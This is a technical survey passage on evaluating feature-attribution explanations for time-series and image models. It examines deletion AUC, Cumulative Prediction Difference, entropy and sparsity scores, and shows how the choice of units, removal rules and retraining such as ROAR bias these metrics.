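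Later work still perturbed time points but changed other parts of the test. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, applied perturbation tests to several attribution methods on three datasets and judged the approach effective. *TimeREISE* (2022) adapts RISE to time series and evaluates it with full deletion and insertion curves, starting the insertion test from a series of mean values. Its AUCs use accuracy, so they are open to Wang and Wang's objection. Different methods again did well on the two tests, with noisy, spiky gradient maps doing better at insertion than at deletion. This fits poorly with the image results, where spread-out maps did well at insertion.

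In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2024) changed the points in 140-point heartbeat recordings by amounts that depended on their scores, instead of removing points one by one. They used the typical shape of a class as a guide and plotted the loss of accuracy against the degree of change. This test uses the sizes of the scores, whereas a flipping test uses only their order. Squaring a list of positive scores could therefore change the result of this test but not that of a flipping test.

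### Cumulative Prediction Difference

Tests that compare only the starting and final outputs can mislead when some units lower the output. Suppose the output is 0.50, unit A contributes +0.30, unit B −0.30 and unit C +0.10. Removing A and then B takes the output from 0.50 to 0.20 and back to 0.50, so a fixed-share test measures no change. Removing only C changes the output by 0.10, so the test would give a higher score to an attribution that missed the two most influential units.

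Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, made this objection to the usual time-series tests and proposed the Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD), which adds up the changes along the way:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{c}\left|p_{c,j}-p_{c,j-1}\right|.$$

Here *p* with indices *c* and *j* is the probability of class *c* after removing the *j* points with the largest absolute scores, and *K* is the total number of points removed. If we count only the single output in the example, removing A and B now gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A companion measure, Cumulative Prediction Preservation, removes the lowest-scoring points first, so a smaller total is better.

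The choice of test can change which explanation scores better. On a model that predicts deaths from hospital records, Jang and colleagues ranked points by their integrated gradients scores and masked the top 10%. When they ranked points by absolute score, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with 85.5% when they kept the signs and took the most positive scores first. The signed ranking is much better by the usual standard, which favors changing more predictions. But the absolute ranking scored better on CPD over 50 points, by 0.342 to 0.248. Of fourteen methods, ContraLSP, which learns a mask, changed the most predictions when the researchers masked 20% of the points, but had the lowest CPD.

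CPD also has weaknesses. If every removal lowers the output, CPD equals the total drop, regardless of the intermediate steps. In the five-unit example, every order therefore has the same CPD once all five units are gone, so the test has to stop earlier. Because CPD counts every rise and fall, it also counts erratic responses to strange inputs. Jang and colleagues themselves warn that alternating positive and negative points can inflate the total, and ask users not to use the signs to manipulate the order.

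The test was introduced alongside TIMING, a variant of integrated gradients that had the highest CPD of the fourteen methods. LRP and RISE likewise did well in tests that their own developers proposed. Wang and Wang complain that researchers often introduce tests as by-products of their own methods, to show off those methods' advantages. The cancellation problem is still real, but this is a reason to want results from researchers who aren't testing a method of their own.

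### When a lower AUC means a more faithful attribution

Comparing two deletion AUCs is a comparison of faithfulness only under certain conditions:

- The model and the inputs are the same.
- The units are the same.
- The removal rule is the same.
- Each step removes the same number of units.

Under these conditions, both curves consist of values of the same function *v*(*S*). After three steps, for example, each method has removed three of the same *d* units in the same way. The curves can differ only because the methods rank the units differently, and both have the same best possible AUC and the same average AUC for random rankings.

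If the units' contributions also add up, removing the largest first gives the lowest possible output at every step, so the correct ranking has the lowest AUC. Wang and Wang stress that this holds exactly only for additive models. In other models, a lower AUC is evidence of a better ranking, but not proof. Even among pixels, they found that random removal initially lowered the output faster than removal in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights coarse regions. This was partly because isolated missing pixels disturb the network more than connected ones.

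The tests also assume that the scores measure contributions. For the model *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and the input (10, 1), the contributions are 10 and 3, but the gradients are 1 and 3. A gradient map therefore ranks *x*₂ first and does poorly on the deletion test, even though it correctly describes the effect of a small change.

Comparisons of pixel maps normally meet the four conditions by construction. Samek and colleagues gave every method the same network, photographs, 9 × 9 squares and random replacements, and removed one square per step. Deletion curves over single time points also meet the conditions by construction. But not every image comparison meets them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, a study of chest X-rays, set single pixels to zero for Grad-CAM but whole segments for LIME.

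A map that scores time points and a map that scores frequencies can be tested on the same model and original signal, but their units and removal rules differ, even if the researchers describe both rules as setting units to zero. Zeroing a time point changes one sample, while zeroing a frequency subtracts a wave from the entire signal. Equal steps are also ambiguous, because a signal of 200 points has only 101 frequencies, so the same number of units is a larger share of the frequencies than of the time points. CPD has the same problem, because the first 50 time points and the first 50 frequencies are not comparable amounts of a signal, although Jang and colleagues expect CPD to extend naturally beyond time series.

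Vielhaben and colleagues plotted their curves against the share of units and warned that zeroing causes unknown artefacts, which may differ between time and frequency. So they did not consider flipping an accurate way to tell which kind of unit is most informative to the model.

The problem remains even when there are no artefacts and the numbers of units are equal. For example, a signal with two time points, (3, 1), is the sum of two frequency components, a mean, (2, 2), and an alternation, (1, −1). Removing one time point leaves (0, 1) or (3, 0), and removing one frequency leaves (1, −1) or (2, 2), so the two tests share no partly altered signal.

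Suppose the model returns the first time point, which is 3. The correct contributions are 3 and 0 for the time points, and 2 and 1 for the mean and the alternation. Removing the time points, largest contribution first, takes the output from 3 to 0 in one step, while removing the frequencies the same way takes it from 3 to 1 and then to 0. As a share of the original output, the deletion AUC is 0.25 for time and 0.42 for frequency.

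If the model instead adds the two points, its output is 4. The time curve is then 4, 1, 0 and the frequency curve is 4, 0, 0, which gives AUCs of 0.375 and 0.25. Time scores better for one model and frequency for the other, although all four attributions are exactly right, because the share of the output that depends on a single unit differs.

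## How the number and size of units change the score

In the two-point example, correct attributions in different units got different AUCs, but the gaps were modest. On longer signals, the gaps can cover most of the AUC scale, as the invented example below shows.

This example reuses the two-second signal, with its *N* = 200 time points and 101 frequencies. The signal is a 1 Hz wave, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. The model multiplies each time point by a fixed weight and adds up the products, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. The weights equal the signal, *w* = *x*, so the output is 1. Removing a unit means setting it to zero.

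With a linear model and this removal rule, the correct attribution is unambiguous. Time point *n* contributes *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, and removing any set of points lowers the output by exactly the sum of their contributions. The same is true of frequencies. A linear model also applies the same weights to unusual inputs as to ordinary ones, so off-manifold effects cannot explain any difference between the two scores.

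### A wave and a spike

Among the frequencies, the 1 Hz component contributes the whole output. Removing it takes the output from 1 to 0 in one step, so the deletion AUC is 1/(2·101), or about 0.005.

Time point *n* contributes (2/*N*)cos²θₙ, where θₙ is again the position in the cycle. The highest contributions lie around the crests and troughs. Removing the top share *p* of the points therefore removes everything within π*p*/2 of the nearest crest or trough, which lowers the output by

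$$\frac1\pi\int_{-\pi p/2}^{\pi p/2}2\cos^2\theta\,d\theta=p+\frac{\sin\pi p}{\pi}.$$

For the top 10% this comes to 19.8% of the output. The area under the whole curve is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{deletion}}=\int_0^1\left(1-p-\frac{\sin\pi p}{\pi}\right)dp=\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\approx0.30.$$

Larger units in time score even worse. If the units are one-second segments, each holds one full period and contributes exactly half of the output. The curve is then a straight line with an AUC of 0.5, the same as for a random order. The explanation is still correct, because the segments contribute equally and can be ranked in any order.

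With quarter-second segments, the score depends on where the cuts fall. Cuts at the crests, troughs and zero crossings give an AUC of about 0.5. Moving every cut by an eighth of a cycle lowers it to about 0.34, because some segments are then centered on a crest or trough and others on a zero crossing.

The ranking reverses for a spike, a signal that is zero everywhere except at one time point, again with *w* = *x*. That point contributes everything, while the spike's energy is spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. The table gives the deletion AUCs of the correct explanations and the averages for white noise, which has an independent random value at each time point.

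| Units | Number | 1 Hz wave | Spike | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 101 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Time points | 200 | 0.297 | 0.0025 | 0.18 |
| One-second segments | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

A random order has an average AUC of 0.5 in all nine cases, so subtracting a random-order control would not remove these differences.

The gap is large enough for a bad explanation to score better than a perfect one. Suppose a frequency map of the 1 Hz wave ranks 29 irrelevant frequencies above the only one that matters. Its AUC is 29.5/101, or 0.292, slightly better than the 0.297 of the exactly correct time map.

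The excellent frequency score also gives no information about the model. The signal contains only 1 Hz, so any linear model with a non-zero output for this signal would get the same 0.005.

### A correct AUC measures concentration

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures of how much of a list's total is concentrated in a few entries. One is the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. It is calculated by sorting the numbers from smallest to largest and plotting their running total, as a share of the whole, against the share of numbers included. The Gini index is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal. It is 0 if all the numbers are equal and close to 1 if a single number makes up nearly all of the total.

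A deletion curve for an additive model contains the same information. After each removal, what remains is the sum of the smallest contributions. If the contributions are non-negative and the ranking is correct, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{deletion}}=\frac{1-\text{Gini}}{2}.$$

The five-unit example from the previous section has a Gini index of 0.36 and so an AUC of 0.32. For the 1 Hz wave, the index is 0.99 over frequencies and 0.41 over time points. Once the ranking is correct, the AUC measures only concentration. This is not a problem when comparing explanations in the same set of units, but the best possible AUC differs between two sets.

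Two of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria for a good sparsity measure concern how the number of units affects the score. Cloning, one of four criteria they took from work on wealth, requires that copying the whole list leave the measure unchanged. Babies requires that adding zeros increase sparsity, just as newborns without money make a population less equal. The Gini index was the only one of the fifteen measures to meet all six criteria.

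Splitting every unit into two equal halves therefore leaves the deletion AUC of a correct ranking unchanged, but adding units that contribute nothing improves it. Adding five such units to the five-unit example lowers its AUC from 0.32 to 0.16.

Ordinary choices about recording and preparing data can add empty units. Adding two seconds of silence after the 1 Hz wave would halve the AUC of the time map to 0.149. Recording the original two seconds at 200 samples per second instead of 100 would add 100 empty frequencies and halve the AUC of the frequency map. It would barely change the AUC of the time map, since each original time point would become two points with nearly equal contributions.

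Two preprocessing choices for AudioMNIST changed the number of units for reasons unrelated to the quality of an attribution. Zero-padding added time points whose removal changes nothing. Vielhaben and colleagues also reduced the sampling rate from 16 to 8 kHz, which removed frequencies above 4 kHz, where speech usually has less energy.

### What equal shares have in common

Researchers often put curves for different units on one axis by plotting the share of units removed. Removing the same share of time points or frequencies removes roughly the same share of the signal's degrees of freedom, the numbers that can vary independently. For example, a tenth of the 200 time points is 20 numbers, and a tenth of the 101 frequencies is about ten amplitudes and ten phases.

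The white-noise column shows that this is not enough for equal scores. White noise has no structure that favors either kind of unit, yet the time map has an AUC of 0.18 and the frequency map 0.25. The scores differ because each frequency combines two numbers, a cosine part and a sine part. When one is large the other is often small, so the combined contributions are more even. Scoring the two parts separately would give 200 units and an AUC of about 0.18.

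For an additive model, merging units into groups of equal size cannot lower the AUC of a correct ranking, because the best ten groups of five units cannot contribute more than the best 50 individual units. Coarse units are therefore at a disadvantage, although readers may prefer them.

When a transform is redundant, equal shares of units don't even contain equal degrees of freedom. Vielhaben and colleagues cut each 8,000-point recording into ten windows and transformed each window at the full 8,000 points, with zeros outside the window. They count 4,000 frequencies in the whole recording and 4,000 in each window, or 40,000 time-frequency cells. A tenth of these cells holds 8,000 numbers, two per cell, which is as many as the entire recording. Transforming only the 800 points inside each window would have given 4,010 cells in total.

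Equal shares also do not mean equal amounts of signal. Signal processing usually measures the amount by energy, the sum of the squared values. Parseval's theorem states that the DFT leaves this sum unchanged:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n^2=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|y_k|^2.$$

By Parseval's theorem, the total energy is the same in time and in frequency, but a single time point need not have the same energy as a single frequency. For the 1 Hz wave, the top 10% of time points hold 19.8% of the energy, and the top 10% of frequencies hold all of it. For the spike, the top 10% of time points hold all of the energy, and the top 10% of frequencies hold 10%.

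Removing a random tenth of the time points or frequencies removes about a tenth of the wave's energy on average, but the amount varies much more for frequencies. Twenty random time points nearly always hold between 7% and 13% of the energy. Ten random frequencies hold all of it about one time in ten and none of it otherwise.

One could instead plot the output against the energy removed. In the wave example, the model's output equals the remaining energy, so the time and frequency curves would become the same straight line, as would the curve for any wrong ranking. Plotting against energy removes the advantage of one unit over the other, but in this extreme case the test can no longer detect a wrong ranking.

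### Complexity and the number of units

Complexity scores have a more direct dependence on the number of units. The usual score is the Shannon entropy of the attribution. One divides the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives shares *p*ᵢ, and computes

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy *H* is 0 if one unit has the whole score and ln *n* if all *n* units have equal scores. *e*ᴴ is easier to picture, as the number of equally scored units that would give the same entropy. The frequency map of the 1 Hz wave has an entropy of 0, equivalent to one unit. The time map has an entropy of 4.99, equivalent to 147 of its 200 points. Doubling the sampling rate to 200 samples per second would raise the time map's entropy by ln 2, to 5.68, even though its shape would stay the same.

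So entropy fails the Cloning criterion. It also fails Babies, because adding units with a score of zero does not change it. Hurley and Rickard list Shannon entropy as failing all six of their criteria, but they used versions based on squared values. The version above, with its sign reversed so that higher means sparser, fails only these two, which both concern the number of units.

The FreqRISE results of Brüsch and colleagues show how strongly the number of units can determine the score. The FreqRISE maps are nearly uniform on all four datasets below.

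| Dataset | Frequencies | FreqRISE complexity | Highest possible, ln *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 90 | 4.30 | 4.50 |
| Heartbeats | 181 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Sleep stages | 1,501 | 7.21 | 7.31 |
| Spoken digits | 4,001 | 8.17 | 8.29 |

The spoken-digit maps have almost twice the complexity of the epilepsy maps. Nearly all of this difference comes from the length of the recordings.

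### The AudioMNIST complexity values

Vielhaben and colleagues used entropy to compare different units for one network that recognises spoken digits. They reasoned that in the domain most informative to the model, a few features are enough for the prediction, so the relevance concentrates on them and the entropy is low. For LRP they reported an entropy of 6.00 over frequencies, 6.69 over time points and 7.26 over time-frequency cells, and concluded that frequencies were the most informative units.

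The first two values differ by 0.69, which is approximately ln 2 (0.693). If the frequency map has half as many units as the time map, that alone would produce this gap. A value of 6.00 is equivalent to 403 equally scored frequencies out of 4,000, and 6.69 is equivalent to 804 equally scored time points out of 8,000, so both correspond to about 10% of the units.

The next table repeats the calculation for three of the four attribution methods. The percentages are *e*ᴴ as a share of all the units.

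| Method | Frequency (4,000 units) | Time (8,000 units) | Time-frequency (40,000 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 6.00 (10%) | 6.69 (10%) | 7.26 (3.6%) |
| Integrated gradients | 6.97 (27%) | 7.14 (16%) | 8.52 (13%) |
| Sensitivity | 7.66 (53%) | 6.13 (5.7%) | 9.96 (53%) |

The 4,000 figure is uncertain because Vielhaben and colleagues state the unit counts for their flipping curves but not for the entropies. If they computed the entropies over all 8,000 Fourier coefficients, including the mirror images, the frequency percentages would halve. LRP's relevance would then be twice as concentrated over frequencies as over time points, and their conclusion about these two domains would still hold. The match with ln 2 could be a coincidence. The published values are compatible with either a real advantage for frequencies or none.

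The time-frequency result is more certain. For both LRP and integrated gradients, the time-frequency maps are the most complex by raw entropy but the most concentrated as a share of the available units, whichever way the coefficients are counted. Vielhaben and colleagues noticed that their ranking contradicted how the maps looked, since the time-frequency maps had distinct peaks and the time maps looked fairly uniform. They suspected that the hard edges of the windows had added fringes to the spectrum. The fringes may well contribute, but having ten times as many cells as frequencies would raise the entropy anyway.

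Sensitivity provides a check because it uses only the model's gradients, which are the same in every window. Its time-frequency map is therefore the frequency map repeated ten times, which should raise the entropy by ln 10, or about 2.30. The entropy does rise by that amount, from 7.66 to 9.96. Judged by entropy alone, the time-frequency map would seem much more complex, although it contains no new information.

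### A sparsity measure that allows for length

Rezaei and Liu raised this objection to entropy and proposed a replacement. Their case is that picking out two features among many is a stronger selection than picking out two among few, yet the entropy is the same. They first rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With *E*ᵢ for the rescaled scores, the sparsity is

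$$\text{Spr}(E)=\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-E_i)}{n-1}\right)^{\beta},\qquad\beta>1.$$

A map with one non-zero score has a sparsity of 1, and a uniform map has 0 by convention. Adding zeros increases the sparsity, and duplicating every score in a long map hardly changes it. The exponent β only spreads out the values, most of which would otherwise lie between 0.90 and 1. Rezaei and Liu do not state which β they used, so readers cannot recompute their figures from the formula alone.

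Their motivating example is a DeepLIFT explanation for ElectricDevices, a collection of power-consumption series. The entropy was 3.35 over frequencies and 3.50 over time, so the frequency map counted as simpler. Their own measure reversed this ranking, with 0.80 for time and 0.40 for frequency. Percentages like those used above for AudioMNIST also reverse it, because the two entropies are equivalent to about 29 frequencies and 33 time points, but there were twice as many time points to choose from.

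The two corrections also agree in direction on AudioMNIST. Rezaei and Liu trained a ResNet on this dataset and found that time-frequency maps were the sparsest for six of the eight methods that passed their faithfulness filter. For integrated gradients, sparsity was 0.93 over time-frequency cells, 0.87 over time points and 0.86 over frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues explained a different network, so the agreement is suggestive but not a replication.

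On other inputs the measure behaves less well. To keep the arithmetic simple, take β = 1 in these three cases:

- A map of 200 units has 100 scores of 1 and 100 of 0, and its sparsity is 0.50. Raising one of the scores from 1 to 10 lifts the sparsity to 0.95, because the rescaling shrinks the other 99 to a tenth. The Gini index only goes from 0.50 to 0.54.
- FreqRISE's map of the 1 Hz wave had a score of 0.318 at 1 Hz and 0.159 at each of the other 100 frequencies. Rescaling turns the 0.159s into zeros, so the sparsity is a perfect 1. The entropy is 4.61, almost the highest possible value for 101 units.
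- A map has one score of +1, one of −1 and 198 zeros. Unless one takes absolute values first, the zeros end up at 0.5, and the sparsity is only 0.50.

The second case is partly a matter of taste, since a reader can mentally subtract a constant background. The first is more serious, because a single extreme score largely determines the result. The Gini index also stays the same when all the scores are duplicated, but it does not have this weakness.

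No adjustment for length removes the effect of empty units, and Rezaei and Liu want these units to count. On GunPoint, a collection of hand-movement recordings, for example, the frequency map for DeepLIFT on the ResNet was the sparsest, scoring 0.92 against 0.65 for differences between neighbouring points and 0.44 for time points. Rezaei and Liu had expected the differences to give the sparsest maps. They noted that only the first few frequencies mattered and suspected that data with only low frequencies produce this pattern. If so, the high frequencies are empty units, and a lower sampling rate would have made the frequency map look less sparse.

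### Compactness is worth having, but it is not faithfulness

The frequency map's advantage on the 1 Hz wave still has value. Both maps are correct, but the frequency map is a single number while the time map spreads over 147 points, and most people would prefer the single number. If a change of units lets a reader account for the whole output with one part, that is a good reason to use those units. Vielhaben and colleagues had a similar aim when they looked for the domain in which a few features are enough.

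Compactness is how few units an explanation needs to account for most of the output. It depends on the signal, the model and the choice of units together. In the wave example, both maps are perfectly faithful and differ only in compactness.

Compact maps that fail faithfulness tests are common. Rezaei and Liu found that LIME picked only a few features on most datasets, whatever the units, and that most of these explanations were irrelevant to the prediction. On AudioMNIST, zeroing every time point with a non-negligible LIME score changed 0% of the ResNet's predictions. Rezaei and Liu therefore left out the sparsity of any method that changed fewer than half of the predictions. But this filter is harder for compact maps to pass, because it zeroes every unit with a non-negligible score and compact maps have fewer of these units than spread-out maps.

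Brüsch and colleagues likewise warn that complexity alone can mislead, since a map with a single frequency has the lowest possible complexity but may not be informative. In their results for spoken digits, FreqMask, which masks single frequencies, had a lower complexity (3.94) than FLEXtime, which masks bands (6.07). But when the researchers kept only the top 10% of frequencies, the model gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.557 with FreqMask's selection and 0.907 with FLEXtime's.

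The test may have put FreqMask at a disadvantage. FreqMask's complexity is equivalent to about 51 equally scored frequencies, but the test keeps 400. Many of the rest probably have scores close to zero, so their order means little.

The complexity comparison, by contrast, puts FLEXtime at a disadvantage. FLEXtime used 128 filters for this task, each covering about 31 of the 4,001 frequencies, but Brüsch and colleagues computed its complexity over single frequencies. Even a mask that keeps only one band would therefore score about 3.4. FLEXtime's score of 6.07 is equivalent to 433 frequencies, or roughly 14 bands. If we instead count the units each method selects, FLEXtime's explanation has about 14 and FreqMask's has about 51, so the ranking reverses.

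Entropy also doesn't depend on whether the selected frequencies are adjacent. Brüsch and colleagues point out that a map with 10% of its frequencies marked has the same complexity whether these form two peaks or are scattered across the spectrum. They therefore added a separate smoothness score, which sums the differences between the scores of neighbouring frequencies. Two peaks are easier for a reader to describe than 400 scattered frequencies, which would need a long list.

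## What removing a unit does to the signal

In the linear example of the previous section, zeroing a unit only subtracted its contribution from the output. With a neural network, the output can also change because zeroing introduces jumps, gaps or ripples into the signal. These distortions differ for each kind of unit.

### Time points and frequencies

Setting one crest of the 1 Hz wave with an amplitude of 1 to zero adds a spike of height −1 to the signal. A spike contains every frequency in equal strength, so about 95% of its energy lies above 2.5 Hz, where the original wave had none. In the two-filter network of Kechris and colleagues, the low channel's output falls by about 0.006, as the attribution predicts, but the high channel's output rises from zero to about 0.007. Removing one point of a slow wave therefore increases the output for the wrong class slightly more than it reduces the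 output for the right one.

The damage also depends on where the other removed points are. Zeroing ten neighbouring points around a crest cuts a single notch, and only about half of that change's energy lies above 2.5 Hz.

Zeroing a frequency subtracts a wave from the whole window, including any part that was silent. Suppose the two-second signal is a 4 Hz tone of amplitude 1 for one second, followed by one second of silence. Its 4 Hz component has amplitude 0.5 throughout. Zeroing that component reduces the tone to amplitude 0.5 and adds an inverted tone of the same amplitude to the silence. Deleting the tone requires zeroing many neighbouring frequencies as well. The same problem can affect zero-padded recordings such as those in AudioMNIST.

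A related artefact is ringing, an oscillation that appears when a filter cuts off the spectrum abruptly. In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch and colleagues demonstrated it on a recording of a man saying "one", which has a strong component between 124 and 130 Hz. They isolated this band once by zeroing all the other DFT coefficients and once with a finite impulse response (FIR) filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of nearby samples. Zeroing added visible oscillations, especially in the first 2,800 samples (0.35 seconds), but the FIR filter did not.

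The recording lasts one second, so the band contains only seven coefficients, 1 Hz apart. A sum of waves at these seven frequencies takes roughly a seventh of a second to grow or fade, so it cannot reproduce a sudden start. A gentler filter rings less but lets through some of the neighbouring frequencies. Brüsch and colleagues compared the filtered signals, not the model's outputs, so their example establishes the artefact but not its effect on predictions. The artefact matters most for insertion tests and for tests that keep only the top 10% of frequencies, since both set most of the spectrum to zero.

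### Time-frequency cells

Zeroing a time-frequency cell can cause both kinds of damage. Suppose a 4 Hz cosine fills the two seconds and the windows are one second long, with hard edges. Zeroing the first 4 Hz cell silences the first second, so the wave then starts at full height. This jump adds a wide range of frequencies, as zeroing a time point does.

Vielhaben and colleagues chose hard-edged windows without overlap partly because of the flipping test. If windows overlap, neighbouring cells contain part of the same wave, so zeroing one cell removes only part of the wave.

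Padding each 800-sample window to 8,000 points may have caused a different problem. If the code follows the printed formulas, zeroing one coefficient subtracts a weak wave from all 8,000 samples, so the cell is not local in time. For a tone of amplitude 1 that fills one window, this would lower the tone to 0.9 inside the window and add an upside-down tone of amplitude 0.1 to the other 7,200 samples.

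### Differences between neighbouring points

In the difference space of Rezaei and Liu, the units are the first value and the steps from each value to the next. The inverse transform adds up the steps, so zeroing one of them shifts every value from that point on. The series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 5, −5, 0 in this space. Zeroing the 5 and transforming back gives 0, 0, 0, −5, −5, which replaces a short upward pulse with a drop that lasts to the end of the series.

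Rezaei and Liu also added small random noise in each space, scaled to 1% of the standard deviation of the units, and measured the change in the probability of the predicted class. For a ResNet on LargeKitchenAppliances, a collection of power-consumption series, noise in the differences changed the probability about 31 times as much as noise in the time points. On FordA the factor was eight. On GunPoint, noise in the differences had only a quarter of the effect of noise in the time points. The same relative change can therefore affect the model by different amounts in different spaces, and no single conversion factor would correct this.

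### When zero is an ordinary value

Many time-series datasets are normalised so that each series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero then represents the series' average rather than the absence of a signal. Suppose an appliance draws 1,000 watts for a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average is 100 watts and its standard deviation is 300, so "off" becomes −0.33 after normalisation. Setting an "off" point to zero makes the appliance appear to draw 100 watts.

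To avoid this, Rezaei and Liu defined a min-zero space. They subtract the minimum from every point, so the lowest value becomes zero, and store the minimum as one extra unit. Changing this unit shifts the whole series, and most attribution methods would give it a very large score, so Rezaei and Liu left it out of the explanations.

Their results isolate the effect of the removal rule, although they did not present them that way. Subtracting the minimum leaves the gradients unchanged, so a gradient map gives each time point the same score in both spaces. A flipping test therefore zeroes the same points in both, and the only difference is that zero in the shifted space corresponds to the minimum in the original one. The table gives the share of the ResNet's predictions that changed.

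| Dataset | Zero is the series average | Zero is the series minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFiveDays (heartbeats) | 39% | 100% |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 85% | 97% |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 60% | 70% |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 94% | 80% |
| ElectricDevices | 100% | 85% |

Changing only the removal rule, with the units and the ranking held fixed, can move the result by as much as 61 points. On ECGFiveDays, the same explanation of the same model goes from failing on most recordings to succeeding on all of them. The percentages for this dataset are all multiples of 1/23, so the sample was probably small. The direction of the effect also varies between datasets, and the average was the more disruptive replacement for both electrical appliance datasets.

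Rezaei and Liu say they defined all their other spaces so that zero has a specific meaning, such as no oscillation at a given frequency. This makes removal easier to interpret, but a model's training data may not include any input with that property. Background noise usually puts some energy at every frequency, so a recording with an exact gap in its spectrum can be as unusual as one with a missing stretch of time.

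### Off-manifold inputs

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) states the usual objection that flipping tests may give the model off-manifold inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data, and so make comparisons between explanation methods misleading. When the output falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unusual input that removing it creates.

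Wang and Wang measured this effect in photographs. They removed pixels in the order given by each of six attribution methods and in random order, replacing them with either zeros or random noise. With both replacements, random removal had the early advantage described above, which faded as they removed more pixels. The three methods whose high-scoring pixels are scattered across the image also beat the three whose high-scoring pixels are clustered.

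To separate the effect of the pixels' location from that of their scatter, Wang and Wang removed the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest, out of about 50,000, in random order. This lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the selected pixels were gone, which is roughly when the holes are most scattered. Both the information in the pixels and the pattern of holes contributed to the drop, but the experiment cannot measure how much each contributed, because changing the scatter also changes which pixels disappear.

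Removing scattered time points leaves spikes in the signal, while removing scattered frequencies leaves ripples across all of it. These effects are not equivalent, and a given network may be far more sensitive to one than to the other. This supports Vielhaben and colleagues' warning against using feature flipping to rank domains.

They nevertheless saw some support for their complexity results in the first part of their curves, where they expected the fewest artefacts. The model's output changed steeply there when frequencies or time-frequency cells were altered. This fits the low complexity of most of their frequency maps but not their time-frequency maps, which had the highest complexity of all. Altering fewer units also doesn't guarantee that artefacts make up a smaller share of the result. In Wang and Wang's experiment, the suspicious advantage of random removal was greatest at the start.

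The start of the curve can mislead even when removed units are replaced carefully. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes a flipping test on two image networks that replaced removed pixels by inpainting, which estimates them from their surroundings. Integrated gradients caused by far the fastest drop at first, but the drop then stalled. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that mislead a network, and notes that occlusion and LRP avoided them.

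### Retraining on the altered data

One remedy is to train a new model on inputs with the same damage, so that the damage is familiar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this Remove And Retrain (ROAR). They scored the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch. If an attribution is good, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They tested 18 attribution methods on three photograph collections and trained five networks for each setting.

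Random removal shows why they considered retraining necessary. The original network was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but networks retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore did not come from a lack of usable information.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random order under ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

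Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data in which only four of 16 features contain information about the label:

$$\mathbf x=\frac{\mathbf a z}{10}+\mathbf d\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0).$$

Here *z* determines the label, **a** is zero for the twelve uninformative features, η is a disturbance that all the features share, and **ε** is independent noise. The twelve uninformative features were removed first, which was treated as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve were gone.

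They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. This is debatable, because the twelve features measure the disturbance η, and a linear model can use them to cancel η in the other four. Removing them damages a calculation that the original model performs. A retrained model can instead cancel η by comparing the four informative features with one another. The test without retraining therefore gives a reasonable account of what the original model depends on, which is what faithfulness concerns, while ROAR locates the information about the label.

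Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one being explained. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature has been removed.

Redundancy also prevents ROAR from comparing time points and frequencies fairly. Retraining makes both kinds of damage familiar to the network, but removing the same share of units can still have very different effects. Suppose a network has to distinguish pure 1 Hz waves from pure 4 Hz waves after losing a random 90% of the units. Twenty of the 200 time points are still enough to tell the waves apart, so a retrained network could be nearly perfect. If it loses 90% of the frequencies instead, the wave's frequency remains in only about one case in ten. The network would have to guess in the others, for an accuracy of about 55%.

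### Filling in what was removed

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) traced another flaw in retraining to the shape of the holes left by removal. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution selects the object, and the test removes it. A retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

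Rong and colleagues separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask of removed pixels and *x′* the image after filling the holes. Writing *I* for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, they get

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The test measures the left side, but only the first term on the right comes from the remaining pixels. The second term is the information the mask carries about the class. The third term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to recognise in the filled image. With a fixed fill colour, the mask is obvious and the third term is almost zero.

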